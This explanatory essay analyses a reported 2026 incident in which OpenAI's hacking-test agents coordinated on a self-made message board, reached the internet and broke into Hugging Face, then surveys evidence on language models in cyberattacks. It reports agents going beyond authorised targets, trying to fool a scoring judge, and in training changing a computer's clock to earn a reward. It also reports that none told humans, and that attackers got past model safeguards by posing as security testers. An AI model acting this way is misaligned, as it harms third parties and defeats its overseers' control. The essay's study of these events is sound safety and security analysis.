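| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | An alert led staff to the run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, made repairs and restarted its tests |
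| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and, from the 11th, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th without knowing whose they were |
| 16–21 July | Took over some of OpenAI's own research systems on the 19th | Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on the 20th and said so publicly the next day |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data.

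OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code.

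### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, although early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and concluded that a flag obtained in the wrong way would not count. According to METR, most of the work on the board therefore went into finding a way to fool the scoring. Many agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers would contain clues about how the scoring worked.

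METR had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring, and rated this as the main motive for about 60. For about 30, it rated the main motive as getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to get past a judge's check, but OpenAI's version of the test had no judge. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

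The agents' mistake about the judge is a good reason to describe them as having beliefs. Someone who knew how the scoring really worked, and expected the agents to do whatever earned a pass, would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. Instead, they kept looking for a way past the judge, which one could have predicted by asking what a reader of the ExploitGym paper ought to believe. That prediction depends on treating the agents as having a false belief, which is never necessary for predicting a stone's behaviour.

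The agents also met James's test. They left the intended route mainly where it was blocked. The 198 exercises that no model has solved make up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the board. When one way of fooling the scoring failed, the agents tried others.

It is harder to say exactly what goal the agents were pursuing. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One agent still had plenty of computing time left, but others on the board urged it to end its run early so that they could learn about the scoring. It eventually agreed and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." We would not expect this if each agent wanted only a high score for itself. OpenAI had trained the models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it found that training had also rewarded some improvised collaboration.

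The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted the same problem but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Only between three and six of them considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them told anyone.

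The agents wrote down goals and reasons in these passages, but as with any chain of reasoning, the written reasons may not have caused the actions. METR could not check this by changing a stated goal and running the internal model again, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. The objection to the email is the closest thing to such an experiment, since the agent's plan changed when the message arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes more direct evidence from an earlier test of another model, Claude Mythos. The model came across an answer key, and a tool Anthropic was using to translate its activations into words produced text about how the model could cover its tracks.

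METR's findings are also less certain than they appear from the figures. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and it withheld some details of how the internal model was trained. Neither report contains evidence about whether the agents had a conscious purpose.

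### Carelessness and the flock

Newport, who wrote before either report came out, blamed the break-in on OpenAI's carelessness with an unpredictable model. He cited the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were not surprised when one happened.

This explains why nothing stopped the agents, but it explains little of what they did. Someone who knew only that models are unpredictable would have expected an odd plan sooner or later, but not hundreds of agents pursuing the same target for the same few reasons, mostly when they had an impossible exercise. Newport also says that getting around restrictions and hacking into servers is exactly what such systems are designed to do. That is a better explanation than unpredictability, but the two are hard to reconcile.

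Newport calls the idea that a model might develop malicious intent "nonsensical", given the models' "static architecture". He is right that there is no sign of malice. One agent refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. But even with fixed weights, a goal can outlast the run it began in if it is written down. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise, and that agent took over the project and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

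Eryk Salvaggio, who had both reports to work from, offers a more specific explanation in Cybernetic Forests. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, set impossible tasks and left a way out to the internet. Its training had also rewarded the model for text that leads to a checkable result. Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", a crowd of stochastic parrots, and says that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. Such copies tend to behave alike. He notes that these models often write about a man named Elias in a lighthouse when asked for a short story. A thousand copies may therefore all make the same mistake.

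Unlike Newport's, this reading would have predicted that many agents would make the same move, and that they would make it when honest work could not earn a reward. OpenAI's review of the internal model's training supports the prediction about rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run.

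The flock comparison fits the agents' cooperation less well. They divided the work, appointed owners for shared resources and stopped one another from taking certain steps. METR concluded that they achieved some results that even a long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. They would not have achieved these results by all making the same mistake. The agents had the same weights but could take on different jobs because each was continuing a different document.

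Salvaggio mainly worries that talk of rogue minds hides human decisions. He blames the people who built and ran the system and, he says, "didn't even monitor it". OpenAI's software did raise an alert on 27 June, but people decided to let the run continue, which in one respect makes OpenAI look worse. Salvaggio also writes that the agents had no way to quit. They could end a run by submitting an answer, but OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

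### Goals learned in training

Casey Newton had heard similar objections on the social network Bluesky, where people told him that the incident was marketing, that agents have no intent, or that the model was only reflecting its training data. He answers them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

The dates alone make the marketing theory hard to believe, since Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work, because on 25 July the company stopped all training of the internal model and of others derived from it. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *Going rogue* that a Swedish robotics professor nevertheless suggested the theory in a newspaper interview, and that a computer scientist wrote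 to him to defend it.

Newton answers the claim that agents have no intent by saying that a company under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient. That is true of conscious purpose, but the other kinds of intent do matter to a defender, because an intruder's goal affects what it will do next. Agents looking for information about a scoring system will search for files and copy them, while a criminal gang might lock the files and demand a ransom.

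Newton thinks the argument from training data is beside the point, and that if science fiction about rogue AI leads models to imitate it, we should worry more. He is right that the source of the idea is secondary during an attack, but it is a main concern for anyone trying to prevent the next one. OpenAI's findings suggest that rewards during training are a bigger cause than science fiction.

According to Newton, companies train models to achieve objectives, and the models go to ever greater lengths to do so. If he is right, misconduct should be more common on harder exercises and in longer runs, and OpenAI found that it was. Newton holds OpenAI responsible for leaving the agents unattended for days. He also says the company did not fully control them, and he sees no conflict between the two claims.

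Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, raised a milder objection, telling Live Science that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Häggström accepts this but thinks it misleading to conclude that they did not go rogue. In a well-known thought experiment, a powerful AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips without ever replacing the goal it was given. The danger comes from instrumental goals, such as getting access to more computers, which help with almost any task. The agents fit this pattern, since two thirds of the 100 that METR's AI classified showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details.

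Häggström also notes that Anthropic had admitted to three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its own models escaped onto the internet and broke into a third party's systems during tests. OpenAI's haste to catch up with Anthropic therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Anthropic may have been careless too.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the break-in a textbook case of what the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. *AI 2027* argued that companies would want agents and would therefore train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, in addition to next-token prediction. This training would give the models goals based on success. They would try to succeed at the task in front of them, repeat the kinds of action that had worked before and acquire abilities that made them more successful in general. The prediction fits the break-in well, including the agents' habit of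 cooperating, but a theory with goals at several levels can explain a lot of behaviour after the fact.

Alexander at first granted that, in some sense, the AI was only doing what it was told, and said that misalignment was always going to look like this. He corrects himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. ExploitGym's instructions were to use the intended weakness, so the agents disobeyed them and did what their training had rewarded. Clearer instructions would therefore not necessarily have helped, and the people who designed the training share the blame with those who ran the test.

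The same post quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who warned against treating the break-in as proof that current methods for making models behave well don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not used them on some of the models involved. METR later reported that the internal model was neither a version trained only to be helpful nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI withheld details of its training. Shlegeris's warning therefore still applies to that model, though it applies less to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that was involved with reduced safeguards.

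### Negligence and capable agents

Negligence is failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, and how much care is reasonable depends on the danger. OpenAI was careless because it left skilled and persistent hacking agents running for days. Letting a program print random words for that long would not have been careless. Newport and Salvaggio therefore weaken their own case when they play down what the agents could do, because the more capable the agents were of pursuing an end, the less excuse OpenAI had for leaving them alone.

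The break-in also required both human carelessness and capable models. If the staff on call had stopped the run on 27 June and recognised what the message board meant, OpenAI would probably not have restarted its tests ten days later in much the same conditions. But agents running on GPT-2 would not have broken into Hugging Face even with a month of open internet access.

After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions that it gives to customers, which people had decided to leave out during the incident. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100. A few paragraphs of text and some ordinary software made a very large difference to what the agents pursued.

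This does not mean that the problem is 99% solved. Seven attackers instead of 700 might still have been enough, because hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. In July a single agent found the first way to extract information from Hugging Face's servers, and others began rushing to join after a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board.

Saying that the agents had a goal doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as saying that a dog wanted the sheep doesn't excuse an owner who left the gate open. Nobody can fine a model or make it pay damages, so legal responsibility falls on people and companies whatever we conclude about the model's intentions. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, extends responsibility to governments (Toner, 2026). She says that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the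 best scientists don't know how to prevent one. But the US government's safety tests apply when a company releases a model, and no current policy would have required OpenAI to tell anyone what its unreleased model had done.

Toner's first proposal is to run the same tests regularly on the best models inside each company, perhaps every three months. The break-in happened during a test of that general kind, so more testing would also create more chances for another break-in. She also suggests an idea borrowed from banking, that regulators could place examiners inside AI companies. This would address the risk more directly, since an examiner might have asked on 27 June why the run was still going.

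## What is known about language models in cyber operations

The Hugging Face break-in shows little about how much language models help people who want to break into computers, because nobody set out to attack the company. Tests, records of real attacks and flaws that researchers have used AI to find are better evidence. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and hardly any comes from attackers.

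### What the tests measure

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July 2026, starts partway through an attack, when the agent already knows of a weakness to use. Wang and colleagues built the exercises from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and in the core of the Linux operating system. Testers can switch defences on or off. An agent that scores highly can do one difficult part of an attack, but the test doesn't require it to choose a victim, avoid notice or work out what is worth stealing.

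Models often do well on the separate steps of an attack but fail when they have to combine them. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a test designed around this problem. Irregular's staff study a real incident and map the attacker's options as a tree, in which each step depends on earlier ones. They then build a new simulated organisation with websites, monitoring software and employees, some more suspicious than others. The model has to choose a route, notice when it is stuck and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't be trained on the solutions. It acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defenders and complications of a real network.

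The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the end of 2025.

AISI also estimates time horizons, as METR does for software, but at a stricter standard of 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) puts the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of an expert's time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would make them 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make them 5.9 times as long. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

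Models soon improved faster than even the faster rate. Continuing that trend from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 would have given a little over 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in AISI's test that would take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt.

The jump was clearly large, but its exact size is unknown. Six tasks is a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. AISI has also timed few experts on these long tasks and mostly estimates how long experts would take.

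To test models on something closer to a whole attack, AISI uses two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where the intruder already has a foothold. One requires 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent, a 60% success rate would require a 98.4% success rate on each one. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network, a task that would take human experts several working days.

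These networks had no defenders, and AISI warns that its results don't show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. It is adding active defences to its tests.

### How the budget changes the score

On its shorter tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest tasks under this limit but solved it on every attempt without the limit. If AISI removed the limit for all tasks, the best models would succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

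On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and thinks an even larger budget would probably improve the results. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets. More tokens give an agent more chances to notice a mistake and try another route, but a weak model may just repeat the mistake.

A model's hacking score depends partly on the budget used in the test. In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests may underestimate what models can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Attackers set their own budgets, which outsiders rarely know.

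### Taking attack material out of the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot has provided some evidence about whether a model with a high hacking score has just remembered the many attacks described on the internet. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

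Removing the material doubled Kimi's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Kimi still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Most of the gain must have come from something other than that material, probably from getting better at programming and at working through long tasks.

This is one test, and Moonshot reported the figures for its own product. The company's filter may also have missed some of the material it was meant to remove. Even a perfect filter would leave a lot that is useful to an attacker, because programmers constantly write about how software fails and how to fix it. Removing all of that would probably make the model bad at programming. So the result counts against the idea that hacking scores mostly reflect recall of attacks, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to hack without reading anything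 relevant.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first detailed account of a language model carrying out most of a real attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm carrying out defensive tests.

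Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. This is a share of the tasks, and many tasks in an intrusion are repetitive, such as checking one machine after another. People did the rest, which included choosing the targets and approving the most important steps. Anthropic makes Claude, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check the estimate.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle in hacking than in research, because an agent can check a password by trying it. It would be harder to catch a false claim that a stolen document was important.

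Some security experts did not believe the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Other critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same attackers on their own networks.

Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, but the attackers may not have needed an unusually obedient or capable model. Their harness split the operation into small tasks, and the best models that autumn could do short hacking tasks fairly reliably. A model with a 16-minute horizon can do a lot of useful work if other software or a person decides what comes next.

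### ARTEX

In 2025 the attackers had to build their own harness, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download ARTEX, a free program on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after attackers had started using it, but copies still circulate. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one and describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX then runs several agents that turn the goal into commands.

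Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) connects the recent intrusions to attackers' shift from mostly asking chatbots for help to using agents, which Google's researchers had first reported in September. CyberInsider reported that one criminal had used a group of agents to build and launch a large login-theft operation in less than six hours. Before ARTEX appeared, Google's Sandra Joyce had told SecurityBrief Asia that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed.

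The most detailed official account is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. Many people have therefore installed the program, but some may be testing their own systems.

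Attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers. In the 13 November version of its warning, the FBI wrote that this "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer accounts. The version that appeared six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins to" the same number. Sign-in attempts can fail, so the attackers may have entered far fewer accounts.

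Researchers examined attackers' installations and found that most of the attackers had connected Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI's explanation is that these models are capable enough, are cheap, and don't appear to refuse when the user describes the job as security testing. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

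Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation of groups that used ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then used that access to run agents that searched for more access to steal. Token costs hardly limit these groups, which makes AISI's warning about low-budget tests more important.

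ARTEX also makes so many attempts that it tends to set off alarms, and in some intrusions security software stopped it from spreading to the victim's central servers. Its advantage is that it may finish before anyone responds.

These accounts are all based on attacks that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often the agents fail. They also don't show how many of the attackers would have got in with older tools. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, and the program's design makes this plausible. But the evidence for particular cases comes largely from security companies, whose research the FBI also used, so we should not count each new warning as independent confirmation.

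In November Google's researchers announced that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold" (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) used a stronger phrase in its headline, "The Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived". Google sells both AI models and protection against attacks, which is a reason to read such phrases cautiously. The FBI's figures do support the claim that agents now carry out several stages of real intrusions, but they don't show what share of all attacks this represents.

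It is also easy to blame AI for failures in which it may not have been involved. The FBI issued its warning the day after a large Microsoft 365 outage and on the same day that American aviation authorities stopped flights nationwide for hours. Major banks had problems the following Monday. Technical faults explained several of these failures, and *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of them to ARTEX.

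### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, governments from the United States to Japan told organisations to update PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of all websites, or consider taking their sites offline. AI had found two flaws in PHP that would let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security researchers had been sceptical of flaws found by AI because many turned out to be trivial or imaginary. The security company Wiz ranked these two among the most severe ever found in PHP.

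Sabin concludes that AI can find critical flaws that people missed for decades, but Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the PHP flaws had already come up in a 2024 security audit. PHP's developers disagreed about how to fix it, since every option risked breaking other software or slowing it down. The work kept stalling because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

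That changed on 11 August, when a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said that the reports made the full impact clear, and its security team made fixing the problem its top priority. For the older flaw, the new information was how much damage an attacker could do with it. An attack required what Wiz called "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI produced working attacks in two weeks.

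In some ways this is more worrying than the discovery of a new flaw. Organisations have always had many known weaknesses and have put off fixing those that nobody could exploit. If a model can help turn such a weakness into an attack within weeks, leaving it unfixed becomes much more dangerous.

The sources disagree about whom to credit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz found both flaws independently. Calif credits another researcher with the first discovery and the first working attack. The PHP Foundation also mentions services from Anthropic. These accounts don't establish how much of the reasoning the models did and how much the researchers did. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, because whether a demonstration takes over a server can be checked directly.

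The internet company Cloudflare reported that attackers began trying to use the flaws almost immediately. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched, partly because the PHP project no longer updates older versions.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses they found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages secret. Outsiders know much less about these weaknesses than about the PHP flaws. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

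The New York Times had reported shortly before that the National Security Agency, which handles American codebreaking, had asked both companies to pause this research. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The request suggests that the agency takes the work seriously, but we can't tell from it which methods are affected or how badly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

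Secrecy may be the right choice here, since replacing a cryptographic method built into millions of devices can take years. It also means that the public has to rely on the companies' descriptions of what their own models can do. The PHP flaws, by contrast, became public along with a fix, and anyone with the skill could confirm them.

### Whether anyone should have expected July

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI asked whether earlier evidence had pointed to it. The agents had used at least three previously unknown weaknesses in the two companies' systems. Epoch AI concluded that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that the models' ability to do it was not surprising. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on the same author's personal blog, abstatisticalconsulting, says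 that the break-in did not require a jump beyond known abilities.

The evidence for this is strong. Besides the results on AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI cites ExploitBench, a test in which Mythos built an attack on a web browser that was more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during another of Irregular's tests. In many of these cases, the models combined several weaknesses to gain more and more access, as the agents did in July.

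The test results came before the break-in, and someone who read them in June would have had good reason to think that such agents could break into a company like Hugging Face if nothing stopped them. The idea that a model only generates tokens would not have given them reason to think so. However, warning signs are easier to find once you know what happened, and Epoch AI was not scoring a forecast that it had published in advance.

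Scores on hacking tests measure an agent's skill, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it will use that skill outside the test. An earlier incident hinted that an agent might. AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible exercise, and the model tried to get into the system running the test, which set off a security alert. That was a single case, but it resembles what OpenAI's agents did on a much larger scale.

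Epoch AI thought that the strongest models had so far mostly helped defenders, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use them for hacking. It expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one in July if that level of ability became widely available. ARTEX came out at about the same time. Most attackers who adopted it chose cheaper models well behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and those were good enough to steal customer data from South Korean financial institutions.

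## Whether dangerous cyber use requires intelligence

Most attackers who used ARTEX connected it to models much less capable than the best ones, so the danger can't depend only on a model's capability. It also depends on who uses the model, how often they can try, how exposed their targets are and how much harm a break-in does.

### The parts of the risk

Suppose ten criminal groups each use an agent to attack 100 organisations a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is then $10 million from ten break-ins. A new model that succeeds twice as often would raise the damage to $20 million. But if someone released a free program that let 1,000 groups do the same thing with the old model, the damage would rise to $1 billion. A test of the model's abilities would show the higher success rate but not the increase in the number of attackers.

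Real figures would not multiply so neatly, because newcomers are probably less skilled than the original ten groups and a wave of attacks makes organisations fix their systems. But the example shows why a test score is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). Risk assessors normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A capability test identifies a hazard but gives only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Attackers also have to want to use the technology, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda think this depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, works for people with little expertise and gets past existing defences.

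Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, seemed to meet all these conditions. Models write fluent emails for almost nothing. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An industry group counted a sudden drop in attacks that spring and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. So the supply of domain names may have limited criminals more than the work of writing emails did. The tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

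Lukošiūtė and Swanda then assessed a different use, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with individual tasks. They wrote 100 technical questions in neutral language and put them to three leading models of 2024. The models agreed to answer 90% to 99% of the questions and got 33% to 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots sped up familiar techniques but didn't let an attacker reach many more victims, and a complete novice still couldn't have carried out a whole attack with their help.

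They also wrote that they would change their minds if someone automated the later stages of a ransomware attack and released the software freely, because this would increase the risk considerably. About 18 months later, ARTEX provided much of this.

One could object that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test as many as possible and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers have to set priorities somehow. Events since then partly support both positions. Test scores did give warning that agents could break into a company like Hugging Face, but not that criminals would prefer cheap models that accepted a claim to be doing authorised testing.

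AI has little to do with how exposed the targets are. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 statement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to agents that find and use longstanding weaknesses. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reports the agency's forecast that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. If the agency is right about the cause, the country could reduce this risk a good deal without settling what models understand.

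### What repetition can do

In December, Eryk Salvaggio, who had earlier called the Hugging Face agents a "stochastic flock", argued in *On Agentic Hacking and the Noisiness of Language* (2026) that the threat doesn't require "intelligence" or a system that is consciously proactive. A person can turn the wheel of a combination lock only so many times, while an agent can turn it faster and indefinitely until the lock opens. The agent also works with language, so it can "shift course and start looking for a crowbar". He cites Google's record of ARTEX performing 27 operations in 23 seconds as it checked which permissions it had in a victim's cloud account.

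The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is 95% for 300 attempts. At the pace Google recorded, 300 attempts would take a little over four minutes. A person who made one attempt a minute would need five hours.

"Independent" means that the failure of one attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, which is often false for copies of the same model. Suppose a model can always break into one network in every hundred and can never break into the others. A single attempt on a network picked at random has a 1% chance of success. Making 300 attempts on that network doesn't raise the chance, because if the first copy can't get in, neither can the other 299. Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, as METR's repeated runs with GPT-5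 showed.

An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can avoid this problem by making one attempt on each of 300 networks. If the networks' weaknesses are unrelated, he can expect three break-ins and has a 95% chance of at least one. Plain repetition therefore endangers the public as a whole much more than it endangers any one well-defended organisation.

Dangerous cyber use does not require intelligence, as criminals showed a decade ago with Mirai, a far simpler program that contained no language model. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer, describes how Mirai searched the internet for cameras and routers and tried to log in with common factory usernames and passwords. Its early version had only 64 combinations. According to 字母榜, it infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak.

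Similarity among the targets makes this worse. If thousands of organisations run the same software, an attack that works on one is likely to work on the rest, so a single discovery can be more useful to an attacker than any number of independent attempts. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the security company Calif used AI models to help build a program that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything, so the difficult part had to succeed only once.

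Defenders can make repeated attempts less useful by detecting them and shutting the attacker out. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting in and a 2% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who continues until one of these happens will get in a third of the time. If the chance of being shut out is 9% per attempt, he will get in a tenth of the time. This assumes that the defenders act at once. If they take ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an agent working at ARTEX's recorded pace of 27 operations in 23 seconds can make about 700 attempts first, and at 1% each it will almost certainly get in. Salvaggio is therefore right to emphasize speed, even though he calls that pace "not particularly fast".

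### What repetition cannot do

The lock in his comparison clicks when a dial reaches the right digit, which makes it much faster to open by trial and error. If it had ten dials of ten digits each, an agent would need at most 100 attempts, which would take under a minute and a half at ARTEX's pace. If the lock gave no sign until all ten digits were right, the agent might have to try all 10 billion combinations, which would take about 270 years.

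Computer systems produce many signs of this kind, such as error messages, version numbers and slight differences in how a program responds. A program like Mirai can't use most of them. An agent that can interpret them may turn the 270-year search into the short one, but interpreting them takes knowledge of how software works. Repeated attempts can't make up for a complete lack of that knowledge. If GPT-2 had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a working attack, a million attempts would raise its chance to about one in a million.

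The older of the two PHP flaws is a real example. For two years after an audit found it, anyone could try to exploit it as often as they liked, but a working attack came only when researchers used AI. Together, the researchers and the models contributed something beyond additional attempts.

Some tasks also become harder after a failed attempt. An employee who sees through one fake job offer will be suspicious of the next, so 300 approaches to the same person are not 300 independent attempts. The thieves who robbed Binance spent five months on it. Other tasks give no signal when an attempt succeeds. An agent can copy a million documents in an afternoon, but no error message will show which of them a foreign government would pay for.

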